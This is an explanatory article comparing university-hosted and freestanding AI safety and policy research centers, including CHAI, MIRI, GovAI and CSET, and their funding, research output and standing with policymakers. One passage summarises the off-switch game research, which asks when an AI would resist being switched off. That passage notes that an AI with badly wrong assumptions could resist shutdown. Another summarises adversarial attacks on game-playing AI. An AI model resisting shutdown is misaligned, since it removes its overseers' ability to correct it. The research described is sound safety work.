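# University-Hosted and Freestanding AI Research Centers Founded by Philanthropy

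## What makes a center university-hosted or freestanding?

Since the early 2000s, private donors have funded research centers that study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) and the policies that governments and companies might adopt toward it. Some belong to universities, such as the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. Others are independent nonprofits, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London. The group's main funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

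A university-hosted center has no legal existence apart from its university, while a freestanding center is its own nonprofit with its own board. A center's host is the legal body that employs its staff, receives its grants and can close it. A university can also award degrees, which an ordinary charity cannot do. These practical differences are a better guide to a center's legal position than its name or address. MIRI has its offices in the city of Berkeley but is not part of the university there, and GovAI kept working in the same building as two University of Oxford institutes after it left the university.

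### Two centers under the test

CHAI opened in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook (CHAI, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). Russell already had research money from the Future of Life Institute, the US Defense Department's research agency and the Leverhulme Trust. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center without substantially more, and recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to UC Berkeley.

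Most of the other answers for CHAI also point to Berkeley. CHAI's *Privacy Policy*, last revised in October 2018, names the Regents of the University of California, the corporation that governs the university, as the body legally responsible for personal data. That body need not be the employer, but Berkeley's personnel staff may also see CHAI's job applications, and some posts require the university's own recruitment process as well as CHAI's. Individual donors give through a Berkeley site, and doctoral students at CHAI earn Berkeley doctorates. The university could also close the center, which has no corporate charter of its own. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed in April 2024 after the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew its staff's contracts, according to the institute.

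GovAI, by contrast, is freestanding. Its *Privacy Policy* of July 2026 describes a US public charity, tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3), and a British subsidiary, a company limited by guarantee (a form without shareholders that many British nonprofits use). Donors commit money to GovAI itself. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 40 full-time staff at the end of the year and expenses of $11.9 million, about 60% of it for staff. Recent recruits include two hiring specialists, an office manager and a general counsel, who do work that a university center can usually leave to the university. GovAI trains people through three-month fellowships and one-year visiting posts, neither of which leads to a degree.

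GovAI is a freestanding center, and its five-member board has the power to close it. Four of the board members also hold university posts, at George Washington University, Cambridge, Oxford and Georgetown. The Georgetown member, Helen Toner, became interim executive director of CSET, another center compared here, in September 2025.

### Directors, investigators and faculties

A university center is not a separate legal entity, although it usually has a director, a website and a budget and can look like an organization from outside. It cannot sign a lease, own a bank account or go to court, so the university does these things for it. The director has only the authority that the university delegates.

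GovAI ran into the limits of that arrangement in 2021, when it was still part of FHI. Its founder and director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. GovAI reported that Oxford would not let him hold both posts, though the center's status at the university depended on his doing so. A freestanding center can continue to exist as a legal entity after its director leaves.

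A university center receives grants through a principal investigator, someone the university allows to lead a grant and who is responsible for the work. Open Philanthropy listed Russell and seven "co-Principal Investigators and collaborators" for CHAI. All seven were professors of some rank, three at Berkeley, two at Cornell and two at the University of Michigan. A freestanding center can give this responsibility to anyone its director and board trust.

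The whole university is the legal host, but one part of it often makes the decisions that matter most to a center's staff. Faculty governance is the system under which a university's academics make, or must consent to, decisions on appointments, degrees and academic units. FHI came under a philosophy faculty. CSET still describes itself as an organization within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, a school of international affairs. The school's dean, Joel Hellman, welcomed CSET's creation in 2019 and commented on Toner's appointment in CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, began at New York University with support from six of its schools, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. A center that depends on one dean may have little in common, in speed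 or control, with one that depends on a body of philosophers, though both are university-hosted.

### Fiscal sponsors and hybrid arrangements

Many projects begin inside an existing charity, called a fiscal sponsor, that receives money, employs staff and handles administration for a project that has not incorporated. *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2020), by the legal nonprofit New York Lawyers for the Public Interest, recommends the arrangement to groups without administrative experience and to short-lived projects, which can start sooner and more cheaply than if they had to obtain tax-exempt status.

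A fiscal sponsor is a center's host while the sponsorship lasts, so GovAI became freestanding later than 2021, the date it gives and the year it left Oxford. At its relaunch, GovAI thanked the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, for temporary fiscal sponsorship. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* later named Effective Ventures as its sponsor and placed GovAI under the authority of that charity's trustees. GovAI's own advisory board could make non-binding recommendations, which GovAI promised to follow. GovAI's annual report calls 2025 its "first full year as an independent organization". By the four-part test, GovAI was neither university-hosted nor freestanding from roughly 2021 to 2024, which matters when crediting its work from those years to the freestanding form.

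A hybrid arrangement splits a center's functions between a university and a separate nonprofit. The usual partner is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university research groups. CHAI's *About* lists BERI among the center's partners. Some people who work at CHAI apply for their jobs through BERI, which keeps its own records of their applications. Funding can also pass through BERI. In 2020, while GovAI was still at Oxford, Open Philanthropy recommended $450,000 for it through BERI to pay for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI* reproduces the funder's explanation. BERI did not become the host in either case, because it had no power to close the center.

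### The cases

The comparisons that follow draw on ten centers, six of which began inside universities. CHAI and CSET remain in theirs, GovAI and AI Now left, and FHI and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which worked on philosophy, economics and psychology, closed. AI Now says it became independent in mid-2022, and it is now a 501(c)(3) organization. Oxford hosted both centers that closed and one of the two that left, so this group's record of university hosting largely reflects one university.

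The other four began outside universities, but only MIRI began without another organization hosting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its research from 2013 to 2018 dealt with mathematical problems in AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Since 2023 it has put much of its effort into public communication, so it was more comparable to CHAI in the earlier period than it is now.

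METR, which assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, developed within another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, under the name ARC Evals, according to EA Forum's *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*. It is now an independent nonprofit and reports that donations fund it. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, started in 2021 as a group of volunteers, according to its *Making sense of AI*. Its *Announcing Epoch* identifies the think tank Rethink Priorities as its first fiscal sponsor. Epoch AI has since become an independent nonprofit.

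LawZero is freestanding under the test because it is a separate nonprofit with its own board, but it is harder to place because its scientific leadership is still connected to a university. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it in 2025 to develop AI systems that are safe by design, after an incubation period at Mila, a Montreal AI institute with close university ties. The board that LawZero (2026) announced in January 2026 included Mila's chief executive and Bengio, who remains a professor at the Université de Montréal.

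The table gives each center's position in late 2026. "Itself" means that the center is its own nonprofit.

| Center | Founded | First host | Present host | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 2016 | UC Berkeley | UC Berkeley | Active |
| CSET | 2019 | Georgetown University | Georgetown University | Active |
| FHI | 2005 | University of Oxford | None | Closed April 2024 |
| GPI | 2018 | University of Oxford | None | Closed July 2025 |
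| GovAI | 2018 | University of Oxford, within FHI | Itself | Active; left Oxford in 2021, then had a fiscal sponsor |
| AI Now Institute | 2017 | New York University | Itself | Active; independent since mid-2022 |
| MIRI | 2000 | Itself | Itself | Active |
| METR | 2022, as ARC Evals | Alignment Research Center | Itself | Active |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | Rethink Priorities, as fiscal sponsor | Itself | Active |
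| LawZero | 2025 | Mila, as incubator | Itself | Active |

Some of these founding dates depend on what counts as the start. GovAI's annual report puts its founding ten years back by including a Yale research group that began in 2016, and Epoch AI's volunteers were working before the organization existed. The list also favors centers that survived, since a small nonprofit that folded after a year or two would be less likely to appear in it than a closed Oxford institute. The same donor funded centers of both kinds, which helps the comparison. Open Philanthropy gave CSET its $55 million founding grant, according to Georgetown University, and supported LawZero during its incubation, as LawZero acknowledged. Under its new name, it gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*.

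Supporters of both forms have claimed advantages that still need testing. Open Philanthropy expected a center at a major university to draw more researchers into AI safety and to secure the subject's place within machine learning. Georgetown pointed to its position in Washington's policy community, and Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, pointed to the university's students, faculty and alumni in policy work. GovAI expected a freestanding center to have "much lower administrative overhead" and room for new activities, and at its relaunch it mentioned grantmaking and scholarships as possibilities. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, stresses independence and writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR must compete directly with AI companies for talent, which is presumably easier for an employer that sets its own salaries. All of them were explaining or promoting their own decisions.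 Centers with different hosts also differed in leader, subject and period (the selection problem), so a difference in results is weak evidence about the effect of the host. GovAI comes closest to a controlled comparison because much the same group worked first inside a university and then outside it, but it changed its director at the same time.

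## How did the host affect research output and standing among machine learning researchers?

Open Philanthropy hoped CHAI would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning, and based this hope partly on the history of other academic fields. It was studying how donors had built those fields, and its impression so far was that new academic centers were very common in the successful cases. This is weak evidence for founding a center, because centers may have been just as common in failed efforts.

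Russell estimated that CHAI could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. When Open Philanthropy granted CHAI $5,555,550, it forecast a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation in the field.

Neither the grant's page nor the renewal's page gives the forecast's outcome. The founding grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, so CHAI could reach the spending target only by finding other money or by spending the grant early. The condition about reputation was easier to meet, since one favorable advisor was enough. Open Philanthropy later added $200,000 for research by graduate students and postdocs. In 2021 it renewed its support for another five years, with a grant it now lists at $11,955,246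 after updating the amount in April 2024. Open Philanthropy has acknowledged that the people who make its forecasts typically score them too, which would weaken any published score.

CHAI's papers are better evidence of its standing than other donors' opinions. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation from a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes the reputation of CHAI's faculty as very strong. But Founders Pledge relied on current and former Open Philanthropy staff for its research, and deferred on technical matters to Daniel Dewey, who had worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, so its opinion is not fully independent of the funder's.

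### What CHAI's researchers produced

Most AI systems pursue an objective that their designers fixed in advance. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, proposed replacing this "standard model" with machines that try to help people get what they want, start out uncertain about what that is, and learn about it from people's behavior. The mathematical version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a Berkeley doctoral student, presented with Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan in 2016 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

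In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an expert and infers the reward the expert seems to be pursuing. CIRL turns this into a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, their actions, and a quantity θ that represents the person's preferences. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot tries to maximize its expected total reward over time, so learning more about θ helps it.

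The person also gains from this, so their best move is sometimes to teach the robot. Someone who wants a tidy kitchen might start with the drawer the robot would have the most trouble with, even if another drawer is messier. A program that assumed the person was an expert just doing the job would misinterpret that choice.

The same four researchers used this approach in 2017 to study when a robot would let someone switch it off. Nate Soares of MIRI and colleagues had already pointed out that a machine has a reason to resist being switched off if it cannot reach its goal while it is off. In the "off-switch game", a robot considers an action without knowing U, the action's value to the person. It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the action's expected value, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also wait for the person, who will allow the action only if U is positive. Waiting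 is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either alternative.

Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to U being +10 and 40% to U being −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person will block the action if U is −10. If the robot were certain that U was +10, acting and waiting would both be worth 10, so it would have no reason to defer.

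The argument assumes that the person judges U correctly and that the robot's uncertainty is reasonable. Russell acknowledged that a robot with badly wrong starting assumptions could become convinced that it knew people's preferences perfectly, and could then resist being switched off. Founders Pledge made a stronger claim, crediting CHAI with a proof that CIRL produces systems that are "necessarily deferential to humans".

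"Inverse Reward Design," another paper from 2017, dealt with designers who specify the wrong reward. For example, a designer might test a robot on grass and dirt without considering lava. The robot in the paper treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, but as good evidence only in conditions like those tested. Its estimate of the reward for lava is therefore uncertain, so it avoids lava.

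CHAI also did experimental work on existing systems. Adam Gleave and colleagues trained opponents to beat programs that had already learned to play simulated physical games. The opponents exposed serious failures in programs that had looked robust under other tests, and the paper appeared in 2020 at ICLR, another leading conference. A later team that included Gleave and Russell attacked Go programs that play better than any human. According to Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, the attack beat them with a silly strategy that would not fool a person. By then Gleave had finished a doctorate at Berkeley and moved to FAR.ai, an AI safety research organization outside the university, so Berkeley deserves only part of the credit.

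These papers take the form that machine learning researchers expect, with formal definitions, theorems or experiments, and review by other specialists. CHAI chose this form and sent most of its papers to the most selective general conferences because Russell wanted the new model to become normal in mainstream AI rather than confined to a small safety community. CHAI researchers had eight papers in the main program of NeurIPS 2020, including two selected for oral presentation, according to *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022).

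The reviewers who accepted the papers at these conferences thought they were competent and interesting, but may not have come to share CHAI's concerns, since a reviewer can admire a theorem about uncertain rewards without worrying about catastrophe. Russell, CHAI's director, believed that the papers had helped make AI safety respectable within mainstream AI, though he was judging his own center's work.

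Attendance at CHAI's annual workshop rose from 30 in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when it moved online. A little over half of the 2020 participants said the workshop had led them to make significant changes to their work. CHAI selected participants largely on the recommendation of earlier ones, so many probably already had some sympathy for the subject. In October 2022, CHAI held its first government-funded workshop, supported by the US National Science Foundation. Russell counted 51 attendees from fields that included programming languages, control theory and safety engineering.

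### What reviewers made of MIRI's papers

The funder reviewed MIRI in the same year that it founded CHAI, and it published much more about how it evaluated MIRI than about how it evaluated CHAI. MIRI chose five papers and results from the previous 18 months for the review. Four concerned logical uncertainty, which is the problem of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, someone who cannot compute a very distant digit of pi might give a 10% chance that it is a 7, and MIRI wanted a general theory of such estimates. The fifth was a paper about how a computer system can reason reliably about its own reasoning.

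Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors read each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, and the staff and advisors then met for a day to discuss it.

The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was the paper on self-reasoning, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy summarized the advisors' view that the five items together were roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisors thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive.

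Of the review's remarks, the one about supervision bears most directly on the host. Universities routinely assign experienced researchers to supervise new ones, and most of MIRI's research staff were fairly recent hires. But MIRI could have hired senior researchers to supervise them without joining a university. The sample of papers was also unusual, because the funder had asked for work by newer staff to help it judge what further hires might contribute, and it wanted to avoid papers that one of its own advisors, Paul Christiano, might have worked on.

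MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they didn't have time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, we can't infer much about its progress from the reviews. They are still good evidence of how its work looked to academic computer scientists who read it without much help, which is close to what we mean by standing.

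The advisors also doubted whether the research mattered. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. This criticism of MIRI's subject would also have applied to a university mathematics department with the same agenda.

Open Philanthropy also worried about MIRI's effect on the reputation of AI safety. It believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the field and others reluctant to work in it for fear of being associated with MIRI. MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia, and only one recently hired employee had much hands-on experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy offered no survey to support these impressions, but they help explain why it wanted a center at Berkeley.

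A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. The funder instead recommended $500,000 for one year, partly in recognition of MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem. This was still the largest grant MIRI had ever received (MIRI, 2016).

### What the funder later revised

The funder changed its mind sooner than it had expected because of a result on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The method treats these probabilities like prices in a betting market. The prices count as good if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader who noticed a pattern not reflected in the prices could keep making money from it, so good prices must eventually reflect every pattern that an efficient strategy can exploit.

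A highly regarded machine learning researcher reviewed MIRI's research very favorably. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), the funder had previously found nobody of comparable standing with an interest in AI safety who was as excited about the research. It recommended $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's annual budget. The funder was still skeptical because of most of its advisors' opinions and arguments, but it was now more confident that the research had some real chance of being extremely valuable.

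None of the outside academics had reviewed logical induction in 2016, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked the funder to keep it confidential. The first outside reviews therefore did not cover the one result that later impressed a leading machine learning researcher. Universities also have unfinished work, but a center whose students need publications has a stronger reason to write up its results so that outsiders can judge them.

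MIRI, a freestanding institute, had much less standing among machine learning researchers than CHAI but raised almost as much from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a further $2,652,500 for MIRI and a 2020 grant of $7,703,750. With earlier awards, these brought MIRI's general support to about $14.6 million, compared with about $17.7 million for CHAI's founding grant, supplement and renewal. The funder's view of MIRI's strengths and weaknesses had changed little by 2019, when a committee set the size of that year's grant by pooling its members' judgments.

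### One result under two hosts

MIRI and CHAI both hosted one piece of research, which makes it easier to separate the host's effect from the subject's. The research concerns two computer programs that can read each other's code and must each decide whether to cooperate. Suppose each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. The two seem likely to get stuck, because each program's decision depends on the other's.

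A theorem in logic by Martin Löb offers a solution. If a formal system can prove that "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of P exists, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and the programs cooperate. The original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but real programs cannot search forever. Andrew Critch proved a version for programs with limited resources, which still cooperate if they can search far enough.

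Russell reported that MIRI researchers had conjectured this result but had struggled to state it rigorously enough for peer review. Critch developed the formal version at MIRI and took it through peer review at CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019.

The author and method stayed the same, so this case is clearer evidence of the host's effect than the funder's two grant decisions are. It suggests that the university helped with the last step, turning an argument that MIRI's researchers believed into one that outside specialists would accept. But it is one paper, and Critch might have finished it at MIRI. The self-reasoning paper in the 2016 review had already appeared in the proceedings of a theorem-proving conference, so MIRI could publish through peer review when it chose to. Publishing in a logic journal also probably did little for Critch's or CHAI's standing with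 people who train neural networks.

### What counts of papers leave out

The table shows how little the available figures allow anyone to compare. A dash means that no comparable figure is available.

| | CHAI | MIRI | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present host | UC Berkeley | Itself | Itself |
| Annual spending | $1.5–2 million, planned for the first year | $1.65 million in 2015 | $11.9 million in 2025 |
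| People | 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and 5 other staff in 2020 | — | 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025 |
| Papers | 54 from mid-2020 to the end of 2021 | 5 papers and results, chosen for review in 2016 | — |
| Citations | Between 72 and 1,201 each for four current or former students in 2020 | — | — |

Dividing CHAI's spending by its number of papers would understate the cost per paper, because Russell's list includes work by affiliates employed by other universities, such as a group at Arizona State University. Several papers on the list are about improving machine learning in general and have no obvious link to safety. The 2022 report also repeated the staff figures from 2020, even though it described the arrival of a postdoc, eight affiliated faculty and eight graduate students since then.

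The citation figures have similar problems. They count citations to all of each person's papers, including those unrelated to CHAI. Dorsa Sadigh, who has the highest total, finished a doctorate in 2017 and came to CHAI's subject from another Berkeley laboratory. Some of the students also wrote papers together, so adding their totals would count the same citations more than once.

Even an accurate count of papers would give an influential paper the same weight as a workshop paper that nobody used. CHAI's list, for example, includes *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2021. It introduced MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, which became a standard test for language models.

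The problem is greater for freestanding centers whose main products are tests and data. METR is best known for estimating models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks and has the model attempt the same ones. It fits a curve in which the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

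Epoch AI's FrontierMath tests models on original problems written by mathematicians. A computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI keeps most of the problems private so that developers cannot train their models on them. AI companies and outside researchers use the scores to compare models, whether or not they have read a paper about the test.

Tests like these need continual work, because METR needs harder tasks as models improve, and both METR and Epoch AI have to test new models soon after they appear. Permanent staff may suit this work better than doctoral students, who have to publish and graduate. University researchers also made a test that the whole field uses, MMLU, though its fixed set of questions takes less upkeep. METR and Epoch AI are good evidence that a freestanding center can matter to machine learning researchers without a university's name, but weaker evidence that a university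 could not have hosted the same work, because nobody tried it with the same people and budget.

### The selection problem

Much of CHAI's standing came from Stuart Russell's own reputation. According to Russell, almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries were using the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig by 2020. In 2016 Open Philanthropy already said Russell had a good reputation throughout the field and was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority that it knew of. His reputation was one of the reasons for founding CHAI, so it shouldn't be counted as a result of the center's work.

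Some of the research also predated the grant. Founders Pledge dates the CIRL paper to June 9, 2016, while CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) dates the founding grant to August 29. Russell and Dragan had also taught a graduate course on human-compatible AI that spring. Work on CHAI's best-known idea therefore began at Berkeley before the center was founded, and the university, rather than the grant, deserves some credit for bringing the paper's four authors together. The grant's contribution is easier to see afterward, when CHAI had money for more students and postdocs to develop the idea.

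MIRI differed from CHAI in method as well as host. It worked mainly on mathematical theory, and its reviewers doubted that this theory would help with systems built by deep learning. CHAI's researchers used standard machine learning tools on problems the field already recognized, such as how robots learn from people. If MIRI had been at a university and CHAI had been freestanding, with the same staff and subjects, CHAI would probably still have had more success at NeurIPS. METR and Epoch AI began later than both, in 2022, when large language models were making it much more urgent to measure AI abilities.

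A fairer test of the host's effect would need a freestanding center whose leader had Russell's standing from the start. LawZero comes closest, because Yoshua Bengio was among the most respected machine learning researchers long before he launched it. But LawZero is still too young to compare with CHAI's first ten years, and Bengio is still a university professor.

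## How did the host affect credibility with policymakers?

CSET has advised the US government since it opened in 2019, so it is the best test in this group of whether a university's name makes a center more credible to officials. Georgetown and Open Philanthropy gave different reasons for expecting CSET to succeed.

Georgetown University said it won the center over several other universities in the national top 25. It credited its role in Washington's policy community and its interest in the ethics of policy. Higher Ed Dive, an education news site, also mentioned Georgetown's research in governance and law.

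In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy did not list Georgetown's reputation among its reasons for the $55 million grant. It expected officials to face growing demands for action on AI, and it worried that those in national security cared too much about technological superiority. It agreed with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that superiority does not protect a country from accidents or arms races. It thought Jason Matheny's team was uniquely well placed to give better advice.

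Matheny had been Assistant Director of National Intelligence and had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking about him and concluded that they found him credible. It also listed seven other members of the founding team. Four had held government posts, including Dewey Murdick, who had been deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security, and William Hannas, who had analyzed Chinese science and technology for the CIA. Only one of the seven, Ben Buchanan, was teaching at Georgetown at the time.

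Officials trusted Matheny before CSET existed, much as computer scientists trusted Russell before CHAI. Open Philanthropy warned that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for a White House post in 2021, and Murdick took over. Open Philanthropy then gave CSET a large new grant, which suggests that the center had gained some reputation of its own. But Murdick came from the same founding team and, like Matheny, had worked at IARPA, so the change of director was only a weak test of this.

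### CSET's money and leadership

The first grant covered five years. Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million in January 2021, while Matheny was still in charge. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records a further $38.92 million over three years.

The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, and CSET both put the new money at $42 million. That figure probably includes a separate $3.33 million grant, which Open Philanthropy recommended for a study of biological research that could be used for harm as well as good. The two grants total $42.25 million. Earlier awards bring the total to $105.25 million, which fits CSET's statement that its funding for 2019 to 2025 exceeded $100 million.

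Murdick said the money let researchers work on the most important topics without having to produce short-term project deliverables. A freestanding center with the same grants could have had the same freedom.

CSET depended heavily on Open Philanthropy. CSET (2023) listed its donors in bands by amount given. The bands imply that the other donors gave between about $5 million and $22 million in total, so Open Philanthropy's share was between 82% and 96%. A global survey described in Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025) found that only 20% of think tanks got 80% or more of their funding from a single donor. In CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Open Philanthropy is still alone in the top band, but that band now starts at $10 million instead of $100 million, so the list no longer shows how large its share is.

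CSET had promised to diversify its funding, and its list of gifts made in 2025 looks different. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) names two donors of $1 million or more, Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and three foundations each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple, the chipmaker Nvidia and the defense contractor Leidos gave smaller amounts. Open Philanthropy is not on the list, though CSET may still have been spending its earlier grants.

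CSET's other donors, existing and new, may find it hard to replace Open Philanthropy's funding. One of the larger ones, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, gave a 12-month grant of $275,000 in October 2024, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University*. Open Philanthropy's grants averaged about $15 million a year from 2019 to 2025.

Helen Toner, who worked at Open Philanthropy before helping to found CSET, succeeded Murdick in September 2025. She was still interim director when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026, according to CSET's *Helen Toner*. CSET's *Our Team* now lists her as executive director.

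### How much is a university's name worth?

CSET's credibility could have come from Georgetown's name, but it could also have come from staff with government experience, data that nobody else had, or closeness to officials, none of which requires a university.

A university's name lends less credibility with the American public than it once did, especially among Republicans. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Higher Education Slips Back Slightly* reports that 38% of US adults surveyed in June 2026 had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in higher education, down from 57% in 2015. Among Republicans, the figure fell from 56% to 23% over the same period. In 2026 it was 50% among Democrats and 39% among independents.

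Among people who lacked confidence, 31% mentioned political agendas on campus and 30% mentioned cost. A suspicion of political bias is more relevant than cost to whether a senator should believe a report on Chinese chips. People thought better of universities' research. Gallup's *Just 12% of Americans Say Four-Year Colleges Are Affordable* reported that 53% said four-year colleges did an excellent or good job of finding new discoveries, the highest rating of the seven attributes in the survey.

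Officials' trust in scientists may differ from the public's. Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around US politics, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists and judges, and about 1,000 likely voters. In both parties, the professionals trusted scientists more than the voters did.

The gap between the parties was still wide. Among the professionals, 96.0% of Democrats and 63.7% of Republicans trusted scientists at least partially to create unbiased and accurate knowledge. Only 9.9% of Republicans trusted them completely, compared with 44.1% of Democrats. Similarly, 61.2% of Democrats but only 22.8% of Republicans called the National Academies, which advise the government on science, "very trustworthy" on public policy.

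Furnas and colleagues also studied what policymakers cite. They matched scientific papers to 49,345 reports and hearing documents from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 think tanks with a clear political leaning. Documents from committees under Democratic control were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from committees under Republican control. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones.

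Some of that gap could arise because the parties are good at running different committees or care about different subjects. The researchers therefore looked at committees that changed hands. A committee that passed from Republican to Democratic control cited science 196 more times, on average, in the following two-year Congress.

The two parties also cited mostly different papers, with only 5% to 6% of the cited papers appearing in documents from both. A low overlap was partly inevitable because most papers were cited only once. But when the researchers shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number for each party and each paper the same, the overlap was 12% to 13%. In later work on 191,244 cited papers, the same group put the actual overlap at 6.7%, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan cited science is rarely used by policymakers*.

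Two think tanks' documents on the minimum wage cited 62 papers between them, with only one in common. The left-leaning Urban Institute cited papers on how a higher minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited papers almost entirely on jobs and the supply of labor. Each seems to have looked for research on the effects it already cared about, and a university's name on a paper would not have changed that.

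These results suggest that Georgetown's name helps CSET more with Democrats than with Republicans, but the evidence is indirect. The survey was about scientists and scientific organizations, while CSET's staff include lawyers, linguists and former intelligence officers. The study of think tanks left out nonpartisan ones, and CSET describes itself as nonpartisan. In a preliminary analysis of hearing witnesses, Furnas and colleagues also found no sign that Republicans relied more than Democrats on witnesses from outside universities and research.

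CSET's own experience also suggests that its credibility does not depend much on its university's name. In 2025, when Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, CSET staff testified about trade secrets in AI to a House subcommittee and about Chinese technology transfer to a Senate committee. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, gave the main speech at a CSET conference that October. If distrust of universities had been a serious handicap, CSET should have had more trouble arranging these appearances. Its work on competition with China probably interested Republicans enough to outweigh any doubts about its host.

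### Staff, data and access

A freestanding center can also hire former officials. Danzig, a former Navy Secretary, did not need a university to be credible on naval and military technology. He wrote *Technology Roulette* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a freestanding think tank in Washington. Open Philanthropy cited the report in its case for CSET.

CSET has kept recruiting from government. Its new director of analysis, Cara LaPointe, came from the Department of the Navy, according to HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*, and had earlier helped found a research institute at Johns Hopkins University. By August 2021, according to CSET, former staff were also working at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress. These moves gave CSET contacts in government who knew its work, but make it hard to tell whether officials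 were responding to a report or to a former colleague.

Another center could copy CSET's hiring more easily than its data. By the end of 2023, CSET had translated 510 foreign-language documents, mostly Chinese, and published 192 of them. Its translation of a Chinese plan may be the only English version available to a US official. In 2025, CSET examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military and identified the companies selling to it, including newer suppliers outside the traditional state-owned defense industry. Officials could check such findings against the documents without having to trust CSET's opinions or Georgetown's reputation.

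Georgetown helped with CSET's translation and data work by supplying students. CSET had 37 Georgetown student interns in 2023, alongside 63 full-time staff, and students had also supported its early reports. But the work mainly required translators, data specialists and several years of secure funding. Epoch AI collects data on AI models and computing power without a university host, so a freestanding center can also gain credibility from this kind of work.

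A center's closeness to officials is harder to measure. CSET counted more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers" in 2023, but that total appears to combine more than 300 briefings and eight testimonies with more than 300 media interviews and quotations. The briefings alone are still a lot for an organization of its size.

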